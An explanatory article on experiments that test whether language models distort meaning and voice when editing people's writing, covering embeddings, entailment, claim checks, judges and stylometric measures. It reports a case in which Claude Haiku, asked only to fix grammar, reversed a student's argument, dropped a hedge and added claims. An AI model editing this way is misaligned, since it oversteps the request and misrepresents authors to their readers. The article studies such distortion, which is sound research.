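# Testing whether language models distort what people write: experiments on changes of meaning and voice

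## What a distortion test asks

Many people use large language models, which are programs that generate text, to correct, shorten or polish their emails, essays and reports. A distortion test is an experiment that checks whether the model's edits also change the author's meaning or voice in a consistent direction, beyond what the request allowed. In the simplest design, researchers take texts that people wrote without a model's help, have a model edit them with the same instruction, and measure how the edited versions differ from the originals.

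Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, give the example of an essay on self-driving cars that a university student wrote in 2021 as a possible opinion piece for a local newspaper. The student expected "lingering tension" while the cars were gradually introduced, and concluded that America was "perhaps" not ready for them "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". The researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku to edit the essay for grammar only. The model removed the "perhaps" and reversed the student's reason, so that the edited essay says America is not ready "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits".

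The edit reverses the student's reason for waiting, which was that the benefits at best equal the costs. In the edited text, the costs at most equal the benefits, which is a reason to go ahead, yet the sentence still concludes that the country should wait. The edit also adds two claims: that the tension would last until production costs come down, and that America will be unready only until it can introduce the cars efficiently. None of these changes was needed to fix a grammatical error.

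Abdulhai and colleagues ran edits both with and without a human expert's comments attached to the instruction, and where they print this example they do not say which kind of edit it was. If an expert had told the student to say more about costs, the model may have added the clause on production costs in response. But an expert is unlikely to have asked for a reason that conflicts with the conclusion it is meant to support.

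### Meaning and voice

The meaning of a text is what it claims, how strongly, on what grounds and with what stance. Voice is an author's recurring habits of expression, which make the text sound like that person. The self-driving-car edit changed the meaning by adding a claim, removing a hedge and reversing one of the grounds. It also changed the voice a little by replacing "perks" and "cons" with "benefits" and "drawbacks".

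Meaning and voice can change independently. Suppose someone writes "I probably can't make Friday, sorry!" Changing this to "Unfortunately, it is unlikely that I will be able to attend on Friday" more or less keeps the claim, the doubt and the apology, but loses the writer's voice. Deleting "probably" keeps the voice but turns a likely absence into a certain one. Although that edit removes only one word, it might lead a dinner host to give away the writer's place.

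Other cases are harder to classify. Removing a hedge usually changes meaning, because "America is not ready" is a stronger claim than "perhaps America is not ready". But some people write "I think" or "perhaps" out of habit, without any particular doubt, and an editor who cuts every one of them from forty emails has also altered a trait of the writer. In "perhaps you could send me the file", the word expresses politeness, not doubt, so removing it changes the stance toward the reader.

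Writing out a contraction mostly changes the voice, but it may also change the meaning slightly, because "I do not want to see him" can sound firmer than "I don't want to see him". A single case hardly matters for voice or meaning. But if a model writes out nearly every contraction in nearly every text, it makes a chatty writer sound formal.

An editor can also distort a text by replacing an anecdote with a statistic. Suppose a writer argues for self-driving cars by telling how her grandmother gave up her licence and stopped visiting her sister, and the edited text instead cites a figure on isolation among older people who no longer drive. The conclusion may be the same, but the reasons for it have changed, and those are part of the text's meaning. The voice has changed too, if the writer usually argues from her own life. The edit also makes her vouch for a number she never looked up.

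### What the instruction allows

Whether any of these changes is a distortion depends partly on the instruction. A person who asks for a more formal email, for example, is also asking for the contractions to be removed. A change is licensed if the instruction asked for it or plainly allowed it. Distortion is a change of meaning or voice that the instruction did not license and that recurs in the same direction across texts.

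Abdulhai and colleagues used five instructions that permit quite different changes. The grammar edit was to fix surface errors without changing content, the minimal edit was to make only necessary corrections, and the general edit was to improve the essay comprehensively. Completion and expansion explicitly call for new material, so finding that the model added content under those two would not be surprising. A reasonable reading of what three everyday requests permit might be as follows.

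| Change in the edited text | "Fix the grammar" | "Improve this" | "Rewrite this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two run-together sentences separated | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Don't" written out as "do not" | No | Arguable | Yes |
| "Perhaps" deleted from a claim | No | Arguable | Arguable |
| Anecdote replaced by a statistic | No | No | Arguable |
| Reason for the conclusion reversed | No | No | No |

Other readers would fill in some cells differently, and the answers also depend on context. In a job application, for example, "improve this" probably does permit removing contractions. Most of the doubtful cells are under the vaguer requests, so a grammar-only instruction is a clearer test than "improve this", even though people may well type "improve this" more often.

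Anthropic has published its own view of how far a request reaches. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long statement of how the company wants its Claude models to behave, says that requests should be read "neither too literally nor too liberally". In one of its examples, a user who asks for better flow in an essay probably does not want radical changes, so substantive edits to the content would take the request too liberally. Another example, about code, carries over fairly well to editing. A model that is fixing one bug should point out any others it notices, without necessarily fixing them. Similarly, a model editing an essay would note that an argument looks weak but leave the argument alone. Where a request is truly ambiguous, the model should ask. Fixing grammar is a narrower job than improving flow, so by this standard, reversing the reason in the self-driving-car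 essay went well beyond the request.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the October 2025 edition of that company's equivalent document, is more general. It directs the model to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its literal wording, but never to pursue goals that the instruction neither states nor logically dictates. A separate rule on side effects requires the model to tailor its actions narrowly to the objective and avoid bad surprises. The listed side effects include purchases, sent emails and deleted files, so a reader has to extend the rule to cover an edit that removes a "perhaps".

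OpenAI has revised the document since then, most recently on October 29, 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, lists faithfulness to human intent first among five values. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI does not mean literal obedience by this. Infobae also reports that the company dropped most of its detailed style guidance because style should follow each user's preferences, which the model should infer from the user's comments and context. For an editing request, the pasted text is rather good evidence of how its author likes to write. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, went through a comparison of the old and new editions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. Both companies concede that their models do not always follow these documents, so it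 takes an experiment to find out what a model does with an actual request.

### The parts of a test

Every distortion test has the same skeleton. There is a source text *x*, an instruction *i*, and an edited text *y* that the model returns when it gets *x* and *i*. There is also a measure *f*, a rule that turns a text into a number. The shift is the value of the measure in the edited text minus its value in the source text:

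shift = *f*(*y*) − *f*(*x*)

Let *f* be the number of contractions per 100 words. A 200-word email with six contractions has *f* = 3. If the edited email is also 200 words long and keeps two of them, it has *f* = 1, and the shift is −2.

The choice of *f* determines which changes the researcher can find. A count of hedging words would register the lost "perhaps" in the self-driving-car essay as a shift of −1 but miss the reversed reason, and a count of contractions would miss both. Most models also choose their words partly at random, so they will usually return a somewhat different edited text *y* each time they get the same *x* and *i*. A careful researcher therefore collects several edits of each text.

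The formula does not include the instruction, so a fall in hedging has the same value whether or not the author asked for it. The researcher has to determine separately which changes the instruction allows. One way is to choose *i* and *f* so that almost any change in *f* falls outside the request. For example, nearly all of the shift in hedging words is outside the request if the instruction is "fix the grammar", but almost none of it is if the instruction is "make this sound more confident". Another way is to have people judge each change against the instruction, but this is slow, and the judges will disagree about some of the cells in the table above.

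Some measures compare the two texts directly, such as the share of words that the editor replaced. These measures are distances, so they show how much a text changed but not in which direction.

### Four questions

With shifts in hand, a researcher can put four questions to the data, in this order.

1. Did the text change? Some shift on some measure is nearly certain, since a model that corrects a comma has already changed the text.
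2. Did it change more than a baseline? A baseline is the amount of change to expect without the effect under test. It might be the variation between repeated edits by the same model, or the change that a human editor makes to the same text.
3. Did many texts change the same way? One lost hedge is an accident. If hedges disappear from eighty essays out of a hundred, the model has a tendency.
4. Does the change matter to the author or to a reader? A shift can be regular and still too slight for anyone to notice or mind.

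For the second question, if *h* is a human editor's version of the same source text, the model's shift minus the human's shift is [*f*(*y*) − *f*(*x*)] − [*f*(*h*) − *f*(*x*)]. Because *f*(*x*) cancels, this equals *f*(*y*) − *f*(*h*), which compares the two edits directly. The comparison is fair only if the human and the model worked from the same instruction.

An average alone cannot answer the third question. Suppose a model adds two contractions per 100 words to half of a set of emails and removes two per 100 words from the other half. The average shift is zero, although every email changed. If the formal writers gained contractions and the chatty ones lost them, the emails now resemble each other more than before. This reduction in the differences between texts is called compression.

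The author and reader can disagree on the fourth question, and an author can have mixed feelings about it. In a trial by Abdulhai and colleagues, people who relied heavily on a model to write new essays found the results less in their own voice than people who wrote without one did, but the two groups were about equally satisfied with their essays.

For the self-driving-car edit, the answer to the first question is yes. The answer to the fourth is probably yes too, since a newspaper reader would see an argument that undermines itself. One edit of one essay, picked by the researchers as an illustration, isn't enough to answer the other two. The reversal could be a random slip, with no consistent direction from one edit to the next. Such slips can also do harm, as when a doctor's letter drops a "not", but they are errors, and finding and counting them takes different methods. Abdulhai and colleagues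 claim a pattern, a drift toward support for the cars, and the evidence for it has to come from their comparison across all 86 essays.

### Statistical terms

Studies of distortion report their answers in a handful of standard terms.

Random assignment means that chance alone decides which person or text gets which treatment. The trial just mentioned randomly assigned 55 people to a group that could use a language model and 45 to a group that could not. Groups formed this way tend to be alike in skill, effort and opinion, so a later difference between them suggests that the model caused it. This reasoning applies only to the comparison between the randomly assigned groups. People who relied heavily on the model chose to do so, and they may already have differed from the rest before the trial.

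A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. Comparing heavy users with the group that had no model, Abdulhai and colleagues report p-values of 0.0385 for how creative people found their own essays and below 0.001 for how far the essays were in their own voice. The first figure means that if the groups did not really differ in how creative they found their essays, about four studies in a hundred would still find a gap at least that large. It does not mean there is a four per cent chance that the effect is not real, though people often read it that way. P-values also shrink as samples grow, so with enough texts even a trivial shift has a very small p-value.

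A confidence interval gives a range of estimates for the true value. Suppose a model edits 100 emails, the average shift is −2.0 contractions per 100 words, and the standard deviation of the shifts (roughly, a typical email's distance from the average) is 1.6. The 95 per cent interval is then the average plus or minus 1.96 × 1.6 / √100, or about −2.3 to −1.7. Even the smallest change in this range, −1.7, is a clear drop. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true average shift.

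Cohen's d expresses how large a difference is, on a scale that does not depend on the unit of measurement:

*d* = difference between the means / standard deviation

For the emails, *d* is −2.0 / 1.6 = −1.25, so the average shift is 1.25 times the standard deviation of the shifts in size. Dividing by a different standard deviation, such as that of the source emails, would give a different *d*. Unlike a p-value, *d* measures how large a difference is. Calculated from the trial's test statistics and group sizes, *d* is roughly 0.5 for the gap in creativity and roughly 1.4 for the gap in voice. Both gaps are statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, but the gap in voice is nearly three times as large.

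A text embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a language model computes from a text. Developers train these models to give similar lists to texts with similar content, so a researcher can treat each text as a point in space and use closeness as a rough measure of similarity in meaning. Abdulhai and colleagues used a small embedding model, MiniLM-L6-v2, and reduced its output to two dimensions for plotting. With an embedding as the measure *f*, the shift *f*(*y*) − *f*(*x*) is an arrow from the source text to the edited text, and its length is the amount of change. If the answer to the third question is yes, the arrows on a plot all point the same way. The weakness of this measure is that topic, wording and claims all affect the same numbers. A thorough paraphrase that keeps every claim can produce a long arrow, while swapping "benefits" and "drawbacks" in a way that reverses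 an argument may produce a very short one.

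## Measuring a change of meaning

Three recent papers measured distances between text embeddings to check whether meaning survives when a language model edits a text, and they reached different conclusions. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, had three models polish and rewrite texts and concluded that the models kept the core content. Van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, gave personal stories to three newer models and concluded that they mainly changed form, not content. Abdulhai and colleagues concluded that models alter what the author meant. Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers interpreted the distances.

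### Cosine similarity

If *a* is the embedding of the source text and *b* that of the edited text, their cosine similarity is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ) / (‖*a*‖ × ‖*b*‖)

where ‖*a*‖, the length of *a*, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the embeddings had only two entries, say (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top of the fraction would be 12 + 12 = 24 and each length would be 5, so the cosine would be 24/25 = 0.96. A cosine of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles.

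For embeddings of length 1, the arrow from the source text to the edited text has length √(2 − 2cos), so the cosine and the length give the same information. A cosine of 0.95 corresponds to a length of about 0.32, and a cosine of 0.84 to about 0.57.

Sourati and colleagues used OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 and found that 87 per cent of their cosines were above 0.95. Van Nuenen used MiniLM-L6-v2, the small model that Abdulhai and colleagues also used, and got average cosines of 0.90 for GPT-5.4, 0.85 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.84 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two embedding models' cosines fall in different parts of the scale, so the higher values in the first study don't necessarily mean that its edits stayed much closer to their sources.

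### What unrelated texts score

An embedding model's floor is the cosine it gives to unrelated texts. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) explains that trained models crowd their embeddings into a narrow region, so even unrelated texts can have a high cosine rather than one near zero. How high the floor is depends on the model.

For MiniLM, van Nuenen measured 0.22 for random pairs of texts and 0.28 for pairs from the same source. The floor of ada-002 is far higher. *Semantic search helper*, a study of software for matching questions across surveys, compared 1,458 questionnaire items with one another, almost a million pairs in all. The average cosine was 0.765 with ada-002 and 0.195 with a model from the SBERT family, to which MiniLM belongs. Questionnaire items share a format and often a topic, so the floor for unrelated texts may be somewhat lower. In the OpenAI developer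 forum thread *Why cosine_similarity between embedding vectors is always above .68*, a user got 0.70 for a sentence about recession and a sentence about tulips.

A programmer's notebook, *OpenAI vs SBERT embeddings on similar vs dissimilar texts*, gives both models' scores for the same 1,000-character passages. The figures are informal, but they are consistent with the others and show how much the two models' scales differ.

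| Texts compared | ada-002 | MiniLM |
|---|---|---|
| Passage from a web page and passage from a legal text | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Two consecutive passages from one web page | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Source text and edited text | above 0.95 for 87% of edits (Sourati and colleagues) | 0.84 to 0.90 on average (van Nuenen) |

A crude correction is to calculate how far a score lies along the range from the floor to 1, using (cosine − floor) / (1 − floor). An ada-002 score of 0.95 is 79 per cent of the way with a floor of 0.765, and 84 per cent with a floor of 0.69. Van Nuenen's averages are 79 to 87 per cent of the way with a floor of 0.22. Most of the apparent gap between 0.95 and 0.84 therefore disappears. The comparison is rough because 0.95 is a level that most of Sourati's edits exceeded, not their average, and because the ada-002 floors come from other kinds of text.

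Tacheny makes a more careful correction by fitting a curve that translates each model's cosines into the similarity ratings that people give. The test covered six embedding models, including MiniLM but not ada-002. Sentence pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had average human ratings of 0.70 to 0.76 out of 1 under three of the models, but only about 0.2 under two others. After the correction, a score of 0.8 meant nearly the same thing for all six. But the curve always rises, so it never changes which of two pairs scores higher. If a model gives a reversed sentence a higher cosine than a faithful paraphrase, the reversed sentence will still score higher after the correction.

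### Similar wording, opposite meaning

That wrong order is common. *Interpretable multimodal reasoning for robo-advisory* gives an example with MiniLM, which scored "I attended a meeting at the office this morning" at 0.47 against a near-paraphrase, "I just wrapped up an early-morning business discussion", but at 0.63 against "I had breakfast at the office this morning", which means something different. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) tested general-purpose embedding models on a headline about a polar bear study that could help fight obesity. Most of them failed to score a paraphrase of the headline well above its negation.

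These are single examples. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, ran a more systematic test with planted changes, which are alterations of known kind and size made to check that a measure detects them. Frias tested a filter in working software that was supposed to raise an alarm when a rewritten instruction no longer meant the same as the original. The alarm went off if the cosine fell below 0.60. The filter let through all 56 instructions with planted changes of meaning, because none scored below 0.83. One that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" scored 0.96.

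A stricter threshold would not have helped much, since the filter's scores hardly separated the altered instructions from faithful rewrites. Frias measured the separation with AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen faithful rewrite has a higher cosine than a randomly chosen altered text. A perfect measure has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5. An AUROC of 0 means that every altered text has a higher cosine than every faithful rewrite. Frias had two sets of instructions, the second written in a separate session without access to the first.

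| Planted change | AUROC, first set | AUROC, second set |
|---|---|---|
| "Must" weakened to "should" | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Quantity or unit changed | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Constraint deleted | 0.480 | 0.467 |

The filter did worst on strength and quantity, not on negation, the best-known weakness of embeddings. This matters for tests of editing because a lost "perhaps" is one of the changes researchers most want to find.

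A reversal of meaning has a higher cosine similarity to the original than a faithful paraphrase does, mostly because the cosine follows wording closely. A reversal usually changes a word or two and keeps the rest, while a paraphrase replaces most of the words. In Frias's texts, a typical reversal shared about 72 per cent of its distinct words with the original, and a full restatement shared only 6 per cent.

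When Frias made reversals and paraphrases that overlapped equally with the original, embeddings were better at telling them apart. The two best of nine setups had AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.90, though the one used in the filter was still near chance. So some embeddings reflect reversals, but differences in wording usually obscure them. The study is a small preprint by one author, with ten pairs for each combination of conditions. One person labeled the texts, which were all short instructions. The exact figures may not apply to essays, but the explanation about wording probably does.

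It also affects how to read the three papers on editing. The high cosines in Sourati's and van Nuenen's studies are good evidence that the edited texts stayed on the same topics. A score of 0.95 under ada-002 is well above what two consecutive passages of one web page got. But the cosines can't show that the writers' claims stayed the same, because an edit that keeps the topic and reverses the conclusion could score just as high.

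A large shift in embedding space is also unreliable evidence that meaning has changed, because heavy rewording alone can produce one. Abdulhai and colleagues found that model edits moved essays further in embedding space than the students' own revisions did, and took this as a change of meaning. Van Nuenen found a weak correlation of −0.26 between how much the style changed and how similar the embeddings were, and took it to mean that heavier rewriting loses a little meaning. The correlation could equally arise because embeddings pick up style.

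The papers also address different questions. Edits can be much closer to their sources than random texts are and still be further away than human revisions are. The edits themselves are the stronger evidence in Abdulhai and colleagues' paper that conclusions changed, but a few printed examples can't show how often this happens. To measure that, a researcher needs a way to compare claims.

### Entailment in both directions

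One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must accept the second. Two texts with the same meaning should each follow from the other, so the check has two halves: does the edited text follow from the source, and does the source follow from the edited text? The result shows what kind of change took place:

- If each follows from the other, the claims are the same.
- If only the edited text follows, the editor dropped or weakened something.
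- If only the source follows, the editor added or strengthened something.
- If neither follows, the editor replaced a claim, contradicted one, or both added and dropped material.

If a model changes "perhaps America is not ready" to "America is not ready", the original more or less follows from the edited version, but the edited version doesn't follow from the original, so the check finds a strengthened claim. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't distinguish this edit from the opposite one, in which a model adds "perhaps" to a firm claim.

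Researchers use a classifier trained on sentence pairs labelled "entails", "contradicts" or "neither". For a longer text, they can test each edited sentence against the whole source, then each source sentence against the whole edited text. Few edits of any length will pass in both directions, since dropping one adjective is enough to fail. The check also misses changes in emphasis, because moving a minor caveat to the opening line leaves every entailment in place.

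The classifiers also make mistakes. Frias tried one on the planted changes, and its AUROC was 0.83 on the first set but 0.53 on the second, where chance would give 0.5. The second set has only 30 altered and 10 faithful texts, so the confidence interval runs from 0.36 to 0.71, and the classifier may be useless there or moderately good. Frias also cites earlier work by Hossain and colleagues, who found so little negation in the standard entailment datasets that a model can score well without handling it.

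### Checking claim by claim

A finer method is to compare the two texts claim by claim. The researcher, or a model the researcher supervises, lists every claim in the source and in the edited text, including any hedges, then marks each source claim as kept, dropped or altered. Any claim in the edited text with no counterpart in the source counts as added.

The self-driving-car edit might come out like this:

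| Source claim | Edited claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the cars slowly would cause tension | Same | Kept |
| The benefits do not outweigh the costs | The costs do not outweigh the benefits | Altered |
| Perhaps America is not ready | America is not ready | Altered |
| (none) | The tension would last until production costs fall | Added |
| (none) | America will be unready only until it can introduce the cars efficiently | Added |

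The edit kept one of the source's three claims, altered the other two and added two new ones. Listing the claims this way shows what went wrong, which a cosine similarity score does not, and readers can check the list themselves. Comparing each line with the instruction also makes it easier to judge whether the change was allowed.

The result depends on how one splits the text. Someone who treats "lingering" as a separate claim, that the tension would last, has four source claims instead of three. They then have to decide whether "last until production costs are reduced" keeps that claim. Researchers should fix the rules for splitting beforehand and have two people split a sample independently. If a model does the splitting and leaves out the hedges, the comparison can't detect an edit that removes them. A list of claims also loses the connections between them. In the essay, the costs and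 benefits are the reason for the conclusion. If an editor kept both claims but removed the "since" that joins them, every claim would still be marked "kept".

### Classifying stance

Stance classification measures only which side a text takes on a question. The researcher chooses the question, such as whether America is ready for self-driving cars, and labels each text as for, against or neutral before and after editing. In their randomised trial, Abdulhai and colleagues used OpenAI's gpt-4o to apply these labels to essays on whether money leads to happiness.

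Comparing the label for an essay's position before and after an edit is a quick and direct way to test whether a model pushes people toward one opinion, but it is coarse. The self-driving-car essay is against the cars in both versions, so its label stays the same even though the reason for the position has reversed. A scale from "strongly against" to "strongly for" might at least show the effect of removing "perhaps".

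Researchers should also count how many texts moved from each label to each other label, not just compare totals. If ten essays switch from "for" to "against" and ten switch the other way, the totals stay the same even though twenty essays now argue the opposite of their authors' positions. Many texts, such as condolence letters or assembly instructions, take no side.

### A language model as judge

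A language model can do any of these jobs if a researcher gives it both texts and a question, but the results depend heavily on the wording of the question. "Do these texts mean the same?" tends to produce a yes for any two texts on the same topic. It is better to ask the model to list every claim that became stronger or weaker, was reversed, or changed in amount, and to quote both versions so that a person can check the answers.

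The judge's own errors then need to be measured. Its verdicts can vary between runs and depend on which text comes first, so a researcher should repeat the question and swap the order. A judge from the same family as the editing model may also share its tendencies and fail to flag a missing hedge. Most importantly, the researcher needs to know how often the judge agrees with careful human readers. Abdulhai and colleagues describe what gpt-4o had to classify and refer to its prompts, but their description of the method doesn't include a figure for this agreement.

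Frias suggests using judges instead of cosines, but only for the kinds of change each judge has been shown to catch. Frias didn't test any judges. A current model would probably do better than gpt-4o, which dates from 2024. But a judge that finds every reversed conclusion might still miss lost hedges, so its passing a text is weak evidence about any kind of change it hasn't been tested on.

### Human raters

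People are the usual standard for all the other instruments, and they make errors too. Researchers normally have several people rate the same pairs and report how far they agree beyond chance:

agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

If two raters agree on 90 per cent of pairs and would have agreed on 60 per cent by chance, their chance-corrected agreement is (0.9 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.75. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 both use this formula but estimate chance agreement differently. AC1 is more stable when nearly all ratings fall in one category.

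Sourati and colleagues did a check of this kind to support their cosine similarities. Four of the authors rated 20 random pairs of Reddit texts on a three-point scale. The average was 2.97 out of 3, so almost every rating was the highest possible, and agreement between the raters (AC1) was 0.947.

This is some evidence that the edits kept the gist, but weaker evidence that they avoided small changes of meaning. The top category allowed "minor differences" in the information, so a rater could reasonably have put an edit that dropped a "perhaps" there. High agreement shows that the raters used the scale in the same way, but the scale may still have been too coarse to detect such changes. The sample was also small. If a model reversed a claim in 5 per cent of texts, a random sample of 20 would contain no reversals about 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰). The authors fairly describe the exercise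 as a brief sanity check.

A stronger version of the experiment would use raters who have no stake in the result and don't know which text was edited. They would list specific differences instead of giving an overall impression. Where possible, researchers would also ask the writers, since only they know whether they wrote "perhaps" out of doubt or habit.

### Testing an instrument with planted changes

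Researchers can find out what any instrument detects before they use it. For each of a set of source texts, they make a harmless paraphrase and a version with a small change that matters, such as a removed "not", a missing hedge or a different number. They then run the instrument on both versions, keeping the labels out of its input and hidden from any raters.

Many existing checks are too easy. *Consistency evaluation protocol* reports cosine scores of 1.00 for identical texts, 0.71 for paraphrases and 0.07 for unrelated texts. Two of the checks in *MeaningBERT* also use identical and unrelated sentences. A measure that only tracks topic and wording would pass all of these checks. A harder test would compare a paraphrase with a text that reverses the original meaning.

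The faithful and altered texts should also differ from their sources by about the same number of words. Otherwise the test mainly measures how the instrument responds to rewording. Some reversals of meaning should therefore appear inside thorough rewrites, as they would if a model rewrote a whole paragraph. Someone other than the instrument's maker should write a second test set, because an instrument can look good on its maker's own examples. Frias tried a repair that combined the cosine with a count of shared words. With faithful and altered texts weighted equally, it sorted 75 per cent of the first set correctly but only 53 per cent of the second.

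Here is how the results might look for a model judge. All the figures are invented.

| Planted set | Texts | Judge says "meaning changed" |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless paraphrase | 100 | 8 |
| Negation added or removed | 40 | 38 |
| Hedge removed | 30 | 12 |
| Quantity changed | 30 | 24 |

The judge catches 74 of the 100 planted changes and raises 8 false alarms per 100 paraphrases. It finds 95 per cent of the negations but only 40 per cent of the lost hedges.

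Now the researchers run the judge on 1,000 real edits, and it marks 110 of them as changed. It would be wrong to report that 11 per cent of edits alter the meaning, because many of those 110 will be false alarms. The planted sets allow a correction:

true share = (share marked − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

This gives (0.11 − 0.08) / (0.74 − 0.08), or about 4.5 per cent. On this estimate, about 45 edits changed the meaning. The judge caught about 34 of them and wrongly flagged about 76 others. The correction is valid only if real changes come in the same mix as the planted ones. If they were all lost hedges, the detection rate would be 0.40 and the estimate would rise to 9.4 per cent.

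The false-alarm rate in the example is also imprecise. Eight false alarms in 100 paraphrases gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 4 to 15 per cent. If the real rate were 11 per cent, the judge would mark 110 edits out of 1,000 even if the model had never changed anyone's meaning. If 1,000 paraphrases produced the same 8 per cent rate, the interval would shrink to about 6.5 to 10 per cent, which would rule out a rate of 11 per cent.

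## Measuring a change of voice

Most measures of voice come from authorship attribution, the study of who wrote an anonymous or disputed text. A famous case is *The Federalist*, a series of political essays from 1787 and 1788. Either Alexander Hamilton or James Madison could have written twelve of them. In the 1960s the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace assigned these twelve to Madison, largely on the evidence of small words. Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words in his undisputed essays, and Madison hardly used it at all. Words like "war" helped less, because how often either man used them depended on his subject.

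Function words such as "the", "of" and "but" carry grammar more than content, so a person uses them at much the same rates when writing about a divorce or a tax form, even though the nouns are very different. They are useful for measuring voice because they are frequent enough to count and people choose them with little thought. Punctuation and contractions are useful for similar reasons. The choice between "don't" and "do not", for example, depends mostly on habit and occasion. Since the same person may write "don't" to a friend and "do not" to a bank, a fair test compares texts of the same kind.

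These features suit tests of editing because fixing grammar rarely requires changing how often someone writes "but".

### Burrows's Delta

In 2002 the literary scholar John Burrows proposed a way to combine many such words into one distance. The researcher takes the *n* most frequent words in a reference collection, usually a hundred or more. For each word *i*, the collection has a mean rate μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ. The z-score of the word in a text *t* is its distance from that mean in standard deviations:

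*z*ᵢ(*t*) = (*f*ᵢ(*t*) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

where *f*ᵢ(*t*) is the word's rate in the text. Delta is the mean absolute difference between the two texts' z-scores:

Δ(*x*, *y*) = (|*z*₁(*x*) − *z*₁(*y*)| + … + |*z*ₙ(*x*) − *z*ₙ(*y*)|) / *n*

Here is an invented example with three words, with rates per 100 words.

| Word | Collection mean | Standard deviation | Source text (z) | Edited text (z) | Difference in z |
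|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 (−1.0) | 5.5 (+0.5) | 1.5 |
| I | 4.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 (+1.5) | 5.0 (+0.5) | 1.0 |
| but | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 (+1.5) | 0.5 (−0.5) | 2.0 |

Delta is (1.5 + 1.0 + 2.0) / 3 = 1.5. The rate of "but" changed least in raw terms, by 0.4, yet it contributes most to Delta because writers in the collection differ little in how often they use it. Without z-scores, the most common words would largely determine Delta.

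A Delta of 1.5 is hard to interpret without a comparison. Suppose another person's text has rates of 5.0, 6.0 and 0.7 for the same words, which give z-scores of 0, +1.0 and +0.5. Its Delta from the edited text is (0.5 + 0.5 + 1.0) / 3, or about 0.67, so by this measure the edited text is closer to the other person's text than to its own source.

Like other distances, Delta doesn't show the direction of a change, but the signed differences do. In the example, "the" became more frequent while "I" and "but" became less frequent, and a researcher can check whether the same shifts occur in other texts.

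### Sets of markers

Delta treats all frequent words alike. Recent studies of editing more often use a short list of markers that a reader can interpret individually. Van Nuenen chose 13 markers from earlier research on style, leaving out those that were redundant or too rare in short stories.

| Group | Markers |
|---|---|
| Function words | Share of function words; share of the text covered by the 50 most frequent words |
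| Vocabulary | Three measures of variety (Yule's K, Honoré's R and MTLD); mean word length; variety of three-character sequences |
| Sentences and punctuation | Mean sentence length; commas; dashes |
| Formality and presence | Contractions; first-person pronouns; emotion words |

Small differences in definition can change what a marker measures. The main text of van Nuenen's paper defines the second marker by the 50 most frequent words in each text, but the supplement uses the 50 most frequent words in the whole collection. Repeating "actuary" ten times would raise a story's value under the first definition, which mostly measures repetition, but not under the second, which measures reliance on common words.

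Van Nuenen also tried five markers of how a narrator tells a story, such as the rate of causal words ("because", "therefore") and of hindsight phrases ("looking back"). These are closer to what a reader might notice, but a change in them can be a change of meaning as well as voice, since removing "because" may remove a reason.

### Dictionary counts

Several of these markers are measured using a list of words. Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that psychologists often use, has a dictionary that sorts words into psychological and grammatical categories. A text's score for a category is the share of its words in that category. Sourati and colleagues used LIWC categories such as tentative words ("maybe", "something"), words for thinking ("understand", "consider") and big words (seven letters or more).

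The program counts individual words without accounting for context, so it counts the "happy" in "I'm not happy" as a positive emotion word. The categories also overlap. Because "if" is on both the tentative list and the list of words that mark contrasts, deleting one "if" lowers both scores. The NRC Emotion Lexicon, a similar dictionary that both van Nuenen and Sourati and colleagues used, lists "beach" under joy and "arguments" under anger. If a model changes "three reasons" to "three arguments", the essay's anger score rises.

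Even when a category reflects something about the writer, the link can be very weak. In the unedited student essays that Sourati and colleagues analysed, more extraverted writers used more positive emotion words, but the correlation was only 0.096. The category therefore accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in extraversion (0.096 squared). A correlation this small can be detected across 2,000 essays, but it is almost useless for judging one writer.

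### Learned style embeddings

A style embedding replaces the hand-made list with a trained model, such as LUAR. Its developers trained it on texts by many authors so that texts by the same author get similar lists of numbers and texts by different authors get dissimilar ones. A researcher then compares texts by cosine similarity, as with embeddings of meaning. This can pick up habits that nobody thought to count, but the researcher can't tell from the cosine which habit changed.

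In training, the model learns to use whatever helps identify an author, which often includes subject matter. If one person posts mostly about trout fishing, the word "trout" helps identify that person's texts. Developers can reduce this reliance on topic by pairing texts by one author on different subjects and contrasting texts by different authors on the same subject, though some sensitivity to topic probably remains. A researcher can check for it by comparing the average cosine similarity between texts by the same author on different subjects with the average between texts by different authors on the same subject. If the second average is higher, the embedding responds more to topic than to style in those texts.

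In a test of editing, this fault would make a model seem better at preserving voice than it is, because an edit usually keeps the topic even if it loses the writer's voice.

In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) chose the LUAR embedding because it was best at identifying which participant wrote each unassisted text, though they note that other embeddings may do better on standard benchmarks. This seems the right way to choose, since a measure that can't match people to their unedited writing can't show that an edit made them unrecognisable.

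### Matching an edited text to its source

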